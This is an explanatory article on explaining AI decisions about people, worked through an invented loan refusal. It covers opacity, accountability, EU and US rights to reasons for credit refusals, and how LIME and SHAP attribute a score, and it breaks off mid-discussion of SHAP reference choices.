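# Explaining AI decisions: what explanations can do, and where transparency falls short of accountability

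## What is an explanation of an AI decision?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, tailored to its audience, of why an AI system produced a particular result. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to score, rank and sort people, and those people often want to know how the result came about. The research field that tries to answer this question is called explainable AI, or XAI.

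AI decisions were once easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on rules that its designers wrote by hand, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Many current systems use machine learning instead. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules, so the system cannot list the ones that contributed to a decision.

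Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 400 + 2 × income (thousand euros a year) + 5 × years at address − 4 × debt payments (percent of income)

The lender's approval threshold is 450. Ana, another invented applicant, has an income of 35, has lived at her address for 2 years and spends 25 percent of her income on debt payments. She scores 380, so the lender refuses her. Ana is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. The provider is whoever built the scoring software, and can be the same firm as the deployer.

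### Black boxes and their causes

A system is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. In a technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) split the term in two. A "closed box" gives outsiders access only to its outputs. An "opaque box" has no structure that a person could follow, even with full access. Ana's lender runs a closed box if it keeps its formula secret, even though the formula is simple. A large language model whose maker has published every parameter is opaque but not closed.

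In 2016 Jenna Burrell divided opacity by cause, and many later writers start from her division. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, restates the causes as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and "cognitive mismatch". A lender may conceal its formula to protect a trade secret, or because it fears that applicants who know the formula will game it. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of applicants moving money into an account for a short while. Technical illiteracy is the lack of specialist skill needed to understand code or statistics. Cognitive mismatch comes from scale and complexity, because a learned model may combine a great many inputs at once in ways that correspond to no concept a person would use.

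The remedy depends on the cause. Disclosure ends secrecy but does little for a reader who cannot use what the lender discloses. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanation tools can reduce both illiteracy and mismatch, but that secrecy is harder to address and sometimes nobody wants to address it.

The line between opacity from illiteracy and opacity from scale is less sharp than Burrell's labels suggest. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people with all the necessary skill may still be unable to survey a model because it has too many connections and weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) goes further, arguing that even full access to a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters may not reveal why it produced a particular output, and that opacity is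 therefore a lasting property of such systems. This argument applies to the largest models, so a lender whose model adds up three inputs cannot use it to excuse opacity.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution knows the reasons, or could find them out, but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. Under "standard" opacity, the experts who run the system do not know the reasons either. "Deep" opacity is the kind that no expert could remove. Ana's case is shallow because the lender could tell her why she failed but has not done so.

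### Transparency, explanation, justification, accountability

Official bodies disagree on what explainability means. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, collects several definitions. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks for easy-to-understand information that lets affected people see how the system arrived at an outcome. A lender could meet the US definition with a technical report that Ana would never see, but that would not meet the OECD's. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, separates three terms. Transparency covers "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". ISO/IEC make no distinction between explainability and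 interpretability, but note that others do.

Transparency means making information about a system available, whether or not anyone can understand or use it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. An explanation is meant for a particular audience, and it fails if that audience cannot follow it.

A justification is different from a causal explanation. Müller observes that a person who asks why a bank turned down a credit card application wants reasons that would make the refusal right, not just its causes. In Ana's case, the cause is that her debt payments pulled her score below the line. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show that people with debts like hers fail to repay often enough to warrant such a heavy penalty, and the formula contains no evidence of this. Müller grants that humans are not very good at justifying themselves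 either, and that the demand for justification varies with the stakes, from strict in courts and safety-critical work to relaxed in most of daily life.

ISO/IEC use "justification" more loosely, to mean information sufficient for choosing a given decision, whether or not it played any part in the system's own process. Their definition of an explanation includes such justifications. They also accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what determined the result. The lender could therefore give Ana a clear and sensible account that meets the definition but omits what caused her rejection.

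Accountability is a relation between parties, so no document can amount to it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement goes against it, from a fine to public embarrassment. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European public bodies. Applying his definition to a private lender stretches it somewhat, but the lender is still the actor, and the forum might be a court, a financial supervisor or an ombudsman who investigates complaints.

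Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He used "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but can still be very effective at securing redress.

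Transparency does not amount to accountability under Bovens's test, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. If Ana's lender posted its formula on its website, anyone could check the arithmetic behind her refusal, but the lender would still not have to answer to anyone. But, as NIST puts it, "Accountability presupposes transparency." Accountability also differs from contestation, in which the person subject to a decision challenges it with a real chance of changing it. A supervisor could fine the lender and leave Ana's refusal in place, and Ana could win her appeal without anyone examining how the lender treats other applicants.

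### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation describes how a model arrived at a single result, and a global explanation describes how it arrives at results in general. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor using a tool that estimates patients' risks. The doctor wants an overview of the system when starting to use it, and the reasoning behind a patient's score when treating that patient.

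A survey in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) contains a typical local explanation. It presents a credit applicant called Emily, who scored 36 and was refused, beside a chart headed "What affected your score". The chart is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to a result, positively or negatively. Another common form, the counterfactual explanation, states which changes to the inputs would have changed the result, for example how far Ana's debt payments would have had to fall.

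The survey also includes a question about whether the chart gives people enough information to answer questions about an applicant's result. A local explanation often doesn't, because it covers only one case. In the invented formula, each percentage point of debt payments lowers every applicant's score by 4 points, so what Ana learns about debt also applies to her neighbour. But in a learned model, the same debt may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, so a reader who generalises from a single chart may be wrong.

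Explanations also differ in origin. With an interpretable model, the calculation itself can serve as the explanation. ISO/IEC use the term simulatability for a person's ability to apply the model's criteria mentally and obtain the output. A person can easily do this with Ana's formula, but usually not with a model that has millions of parameters. For models of that size, developers generally use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its result. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanations can misdescribe the model and need to be checked for faithfulness. Language models can also produce two other kinds of possible explanation. A self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that the model writes before the answer. Both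 read like explanations, but that is not evidence that they are faithful.

The usual reason for using an opaque model to make decisions about people is accuracy. NIST accepts that organisations sometimes face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may have to tolerate limited explainability where a complex model performs better and the firm adds adequate safeguards. But they also report advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that insurers could consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

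### Four audiences

The people who build models have been the main users of explanation methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that, in the organisations it studied, the people who debugged models used explanations most often. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reviewed legal requirements and identified three audiences besides data scientists: the human operator, the people affected, and the regulator, judge or auditor. The public also has an interest, since people who never apply for a loan may still care how lenders decide.

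An explanation made for one of these audiences can be worthless to another. In the credit-approval case in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), data scientists get rules, loan officers get typical customers for comparison, and customers get the factors that would change their result. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) makes the same point about an incident with a car, where the owner wants to know what the car's software was meant to achieve and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

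Decision subjects mostly need something they can act on. Ana needs to know which inputs she can correct or change and how to challenge the refusal. The employee who uses the system has to decide when to follow it. *Transparency and Accountability* describes radiologists who wanted to know how a cancer-prognosis tool compared with human experts, what data it had learned from, and whether it had information they lacked. An explanation of a single prediction would not answer those questions, and an employee without the answers risks overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Employees also have to defend the outcome to the decision subject.

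Auditors and regulators look at many decisions together and need more technical detail than customers do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, that people cannot critically assess results that cannot be reproduced. To reproduce a single decision, an auditor needs a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, output and human actions.

There is little evidence on what the public wants. In the closest study, *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, job counsellors and retirees. Each person considered either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, asked the researchers questions about it, and then decided whether it should be used. Participants asked many of their questions about technical specifications only after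 the researchers gave them a ready-made list. They also asked about the system's purpose, who was responsible for it and how it would fit into existing procedures, and one counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" After hearing the answers, nine participants were more confident in their decision, while four reported understanding the system better and six reported understanding it less, perhaps because they had begun to notice gaps in their understanding. The participants were judging a proposed system and had not just received a refusal, so the study is a better guide to the public's questions than to Ana's.

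The four audiences could each ask different questions about Ana's refusal. Ana would ask which of her figures counted against her, whether the lender has them right, and who can change the result. The loan officer would ask whether the score of 380 is defensible, or whether Ana's file contains something the formula can't take into account. A supervisor would check that the decision record reproduces the score, then ask how the penalty for debt affects all applicants and whether it affects some groups more. A member of the public might ask whether lenders should use a formula for these decisions at all, and who is responsible for the mistakes. Publishing the formula would let the supervisor check the arithmetic and show Ana which figures counted against her, but it wouldn't answer the other questions.

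## Why do people need explanations, and what does the law give them?

Someone who is refused a loan may want an explanation to correct the data, contest the decision, do better next time or find out whether the lender treats some groups unfairly. She may also think the lender simply owes her reasons. These aims require different information, and the laws of Europe and the United States serve some of them better than others.

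### What people use explanations for

Errors in the data are the simplest case. Suppose the lender's file still counts a loan that Ana has repaid, and her debt payments are really 7 percent of her income, not 25. With the correct figure, the formula would give her 452 points instead of 380, and she would get the loan. To find the mistake, she needs to see the figures the lender used, but she doesn't need to know how the formula combines them.

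Disputing the reasoning requires more information. Ana might accept every figure and still object that 4 points per percent is too harsh a penalty, or that the formula doesn't account for one of her debts ending in two months. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that explanation has no good substitute here, because people cannot answer an argument without knowing what it was.

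An applicant who accepts the refusal may want to know what to change. Ana is 70 points short. If nothing else changed, she would need to cut her debt payments to 7.5 percent of her income, double her income to 70,000 euros, or stay at her address for another 14 years. None of these is easy, but knowing them lets her plan or try another lender. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes both planning like this and seeking remedies for mistakes and unfairness.

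Bias is harder to see from a single case. The points given for years at an address might disadvantage recent immigrants, but Ana could not tell that from her own refusal. Maya Krishnan has argued that finding discrimination does not require explanations, since an investigator can compare outcomes across groups and apply statistical corrections. She is probably right about detecting a disparity, but an explanation helps the investigator find the input that causes it and ask whether the lender has a good reason to use that input.

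A lender may also owe people reasons that bring them no practical benefit. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie hold that a fair court must let defendants present evidence even if it would reach the right result without hearing them. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI systems gain power over others and need legitimate procedures for exercising it, however good the outcomes. On this view, a lender with a flawless model would still owe Ana an explanation, even though she would have little practical use for it with no errors to correct.

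### The case for accuracy over explanation

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that the accuracy of a medical AI system can matter more than anyone's ability to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and the evidence that it did so justified prescribing it. If a hospital rejects an accurate but opaque system for a less accurate one that doctors can understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests. London limits the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes.

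Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that a doctor can justifiably trust a recommended chemotherapy dose if the system that produced it is reliable, whether or not the doctor can follow its workings. Their standard for reliability is high and includes expert knowledge as well as test scores. A system designed to detect criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it scored well in tests, because experts have no grounds for linking faces to criminality.

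The argument is strongest for a diagnosis and weaker for a loan. Doctor and patient want the same thing, while a lender can profit from a cautious policy that turns away many people who would have repaid. Doctors can also often find out later whether the patient had the disease, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has less evidence that its refusals are accurate. A system that is right about 95 people in 100 is still wrong about five, and those five can't tell from the accuracy figure that it was wrong about them.

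London's choice between accuracy and explanation may not arise. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two. Where a simple model performs as well as a complex one, accuracy is no reason to prefer the complex one.

Another objection, made by John Zerilli and colleagues in 2019, is that AI faces a higher standard than people do. They suggested that critics ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A loan officer cannot inspect the processes in her own brain, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision. Zerilli and colleagues still wanted algorithms to be explained, but through reasons like those people give one another. They thought that requiring accounts of a system's inner workings set a higher standard than was useful.

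This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a full account of a model's parameters, but a poor one to Ana, who is asking for what a loan officer could tell her. Buijsman adds that other people can judge human explanations, though imperfect, when deciding whether to agree. A bad weight in a formula also affects everyone who applies, while a loan officer's bad habit affects only the applicants that officer handles.

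### Accurate systems and good decisions

Buijsman also responds to London on London's own terms, asking whether accurate systems lead to good outcomes. In high-stakes settings, a person usually receives the AI system's output and makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on how the person and the system work together.

One of the experiments he cites, by Max Schemmer and colleagues, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants without AI help were right 55.5 percent of the time. Others gave an answer, then could revise it after seeing the advice of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. Their final answers were right only 53.9 percent of the time, because they kept their original answer in 72 percent of the cases where the system disagreed with them. In other studies, people followed AI advice too readily.

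The other half of the reply is that complaints and investigations improve a procedure over time, and both work better when someone can find out why a mistake happened. An accuracy score measured at launch does not capture this improvement. Buijsman admits that some of this may be wishful thinking, since developers who know why a model failed often can do no better than retrain it on different data.

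His evidence that explanations help is weaker than his evidence that accuracy is not enough. He reports that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations made little or no difference to people's performance in several experiments. He attributes this to the methods, since participants who saw the explanations did not understand the systems any better, and he cites a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task did reduce overreliance. His reply therefore depends partly on better explanations than most organisations have. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcomes.

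Buijsman proposes changing the AI's role. He argues that somebody needs to be able to explain the final decision, but that an opaque system can contribute to it without appearing in the explanation. For example, an AI tool can suggest which tests to run for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and leave doctors to make the diagnosis and explain it using the test results. At one health insurer, software pays out claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore ask a person for the reasons.

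Ana's lender could copy the insurer by approving everyone above 450 and having officers assess the others without seeing their scores. This would cost more. The officers' assessments might also be less independent than they look, because officers who know how files reach them will know that Ana's score was low. But it would give her someone to argue with, which an explanation of the formula alone can't do.

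### The GDPR and the question of who decides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, turns several of these reasons into rights. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

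Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about her, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears in neither article, only in recital 71 of the preamble, and lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

The word "solely" leaves a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender an applicant's score, and the lender then refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA which data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

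The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which it generally did not have. SCHUFA did have the explanation but would not have to give it to her.

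After this ruling, a company cannot escape Article 22 just by splitting the work in two. But the Court did not define "strongly". If Ana's loan officer gave real weight to other evidence and sometimes overruled the score, the lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 15(1)(h) therefore gave her no right to information about the logic.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the new text, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for lenders to automate. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest decisions. The AI amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 came from the same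 reform package, but they change the AI Act and two product-safety regulations, not Article 22.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what "meaningful information" has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, found her not creditworthy enough.

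CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h).

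CK had won, but she still had no explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, it refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing more since losing. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received, including the score, suggested her credit was very good, while the assessment used to turn her down had classed her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

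The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the other information she had asked for was true. The Vienna court agreed that checking would be impossible with less, and worried that companies could otherwise give false information without consequence. It asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

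### What an explanation has to show

The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result. The Court derived this right from its purpose, which is to let people properly contest a decision or give their side of it. They cannot do so without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The company must therefore tell the person which procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Its explanation has to be short, open, easy to obtain and easy to understand. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty. Sending her a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the decision.

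For a credit score, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could tell her that it used her income, her years at her address and her debt payments, that the debt payments lowered her score most, and that she would have passed if they had been 7.5 percent of her income. It is less clear whether the lender could just send her the formula, because the Court ruled out complex formulas and Ana's has only three terms.

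The Court addressed CK's two contradictory results through separate rights. If the company had never given her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her general right to see her own data, which also lets her check that the data are correct. The company then had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had disclosed.

The words "actually applied" rule out the looser justification that ISO/IEC accept, in which the reasons given need not have affected the result.

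But CK still cannot easily tell whether an explanation is true. A person with some mathematical skill could have recalculated the score from the expert's list. A short summary in plain language is easier to understand but harder to check. The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item, and it did not give CK a right to other people's scores. It left the checking mostly to authorities and courts, which can demand more information than a customer can.

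### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot settle the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but protecting the secret should not leave the person with no information.

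This takes the decision away from the party with the most to gain from secrecy, but the process is slow for the applicant. More than five years passed between the Austrian finding that the company had broken the law and the ruling by the court in Luxembourg, which then sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long. The ruling is more useful to later applicants than to CK, because they can cite it in their first letter.

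### The AI Act's right to explanation, and its delay

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, contains a second right to explanation in *Article 86* (current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). It covers decisions a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

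Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it covers Ana if a loan officer made the final decision with the help of a score, a case the GDPR may not cover. The lender must give the explanation, even if another firm built the system. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. In lending, a revised consumer credit directive may narrow Article 86 further, because it entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review if the lender assessed them by automated processing. Member states were due to apply that directive from 20 November 2026.

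The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though people may not yet be able to use it. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties, those in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. For the systems in Annex III, which include credit assessment and recruitment, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its original date, and the list of amendments does not mention it.

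In practice, Article 86 appears to have nothing to apply to. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1 of Chapter III. In a presentation to member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so rights such as Article 86 "do not yet have practical effect". The presentation was about the proposal, but the final regulation postponed the same sections, with different dates, so the reasoning still holds. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts. A court might decide that a system "listed in Annex III" is one that appears in the list, whatever the status of Article 6. Unless one does, a person refused a loan in December 2026 cannot count on Article 86.

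Some people may have to wait much longer than December 2027 for a right to an explanation. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the systems' design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble adds that new copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Read literally, this would let a lender use a scoring system launched in November 2027 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

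BEUC argues that an explanation should let a consumer recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and report it. It wants official guidelines that tie Article 86 to Article 85, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. It also wants deployers to explain harmful decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain. These proposals are sensible, but they go beyond Article 86, which entitles people only to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could describe both accurately without revealing whether anyone had tested the system for bias. Article 86 itself gives no right to have the decision changed.

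### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty to give reasons is in the statute itself, so an agency could not remove it by withdrawing guidance.

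The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones, and they must be factors it really used. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary accepts more than one way of picking them. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and give as the principal reasons the factors on which she falls furthest below their average.

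Suppose that applicants who just reach 450 at Ana's lender have, on average, an income of 45, 4 years at their address and debt payments of 15 percent. The comparison comes out like this:

| Factor | Average points of those who just pass | Ana's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Years at address | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt payments | −60 | −100 | 40 |

The shortfalls add up to the 70 points that Ana lacks. Her notice would list debt payments first and income second. The lender would not have to state how much each one counted or what level would have been enough, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor worked against the applicant. The EU ruling requires more. A bare list of factors may show Ana where to look for an error, but not what she would have to change to get the loan.

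In other respects the American duty is broader. It applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it avoids the double standard Zerilli complains of in the GDPR, which gives an applicant no right to the "logic involved" when a loan officer turns her down on instinct. American applicants can also sue lenders that break the rule. If the refusal relied on a credit bureau's report, the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can dispute errors. Neither American law gives her a right to have a human reconsider the application.

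### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado has tried to extend explanations beyond credit decisions. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, covering decisions on jobs, housing, insurance, health care and other services. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

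Colorado's new law applies where automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's part in it. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the deployer must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also lists rights to correct false data and to request "meaningful human review". The National Law Review describes the reviewer as a trained person with actual authority to override the system.

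That right of review may be more useful than the description to someone who wants to contest a decision. The 2024 law would have required deployers to state their reasons for an adverse decision. The new law requires a description of the decision, and a company might try to satisfy this by reporting that an automated score contributed to a refusal. The attorney general has to issue rules clarifying the notices by 1 January 2027, the day the new law is due to take effect. How useful the notices are will depend largely on whether those rules require reasons.

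Colorado also dropped most of the duties that would have applied before anyone was refused. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it removed the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This shifts the work of detecting problems from companies to consumers. An impact assessment can reveal that a system treats a whole group badly, but a consumer who receives a notice sees only her own case.

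Only the attorney general can enforce this law, and consumers cannot sue under it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, and deployers must keep their records for at least three years. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is the forum, so an applicant whose notice is late or empty depends on the attorney general to act.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes spreadsheets that require manual human analysis and use no machine learning. If Ana lived in Colorado and her lender kept its formula in a spreadsheet for an officer to work through, the lender might have no duties to her under the state law, but it would still have to give her specific reasons under the federal law.

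## How do explanation methods for scoring models work, and how far can they be trusted?

Ana's lender can read its reasons directly from its formula. A lender whose model combines hundreds of inputs through thousands of decision trees can't do that, but it has the same legal duties to explain a refusal. It can use post hoc methods, the best known of which are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can work from outside a model by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. Ana's formula is simple enough that we can check what each method would report about her.

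### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain Ana's score, the software would:

1. create several thousand artificial applicants by randomly changing Ana's figures
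2. run the lender's model on each of them and record the scores
3. weight the artificial applicants by how closely they resemble Ana
4. fit a simple formula to the weighted results, using only a few inputs, and report its coefficients

Step 4 looks for the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g, weighted by π from step 3, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

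One artificial applicant might have an income of 33, 3 years at her address and debt payments of 22 percent, which gives a score of 393. With enough such applicants, LIME would recover the coefficients 2, 5 and −4, because the lender's formula is already a weighted sum. With a learned model, the fit is only approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the simple formula fits the model and showing users the result.

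LIME can expose faults that accuracy scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model got 94 percent of its test cases right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

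### SHAP: dividing up the shortfall

LIME's coefficients describe how steeply the score changes near Ana's input values, but not how much each input contributed to her refusal. Shapley values measure that contribution by dividing the gap between her score and a reference score among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Several researchers had already applied them to models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought their methods together with LIME and others in a single framework, SHAP.

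For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have values from other applicants. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when input i switches to Ana's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

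People often describe a Shapley value as an input's "average contribution". The calculation starts with a typical applicant, switches the inputs to Ana's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs, then averages each input's changes across all the orders.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40, has lived at the same address for 6 years and spends 15 percent of income on debt payments, for a score of 450. If the inputs vary independently of each other, Ana's attributions are:

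| Input | Average applicant | Ana | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | 2 × (35 − 40) | −10 |
| Years at address | 6 | 2 | 5 × (2 − 6) | −20 |
| Debt payments | 15 | 25 | −4 × (25 − 15) | −40 |

They add up to −70, the difference between 380 and 450. The order makes no difference here because the formula only adds its terms. In a learned model, the effect of debt may depend on income, in which case the order matters and the averaging affects the result.

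Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions and the reference score must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The result is unique only once somebody has chosen the reference and decided what a "missing" input means, so it doesn't prove that SHAP gives the correct explanation.

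### The choice of reference

The American method in the previous section compared Ana with applicants who only just pass. On average, they have an income of 45, 4 years at their address and debt payments of 15 percent, and they also score 450. Against them, Ana's attributions are −20 for income, −10 for years at address and −40 for debt. Income is now her second reason for refusal instead of her third, although neither Ana nor the formula has changed. If the reference is an imaginary applicant with zeros for everything, income counts 70 points in her favour.

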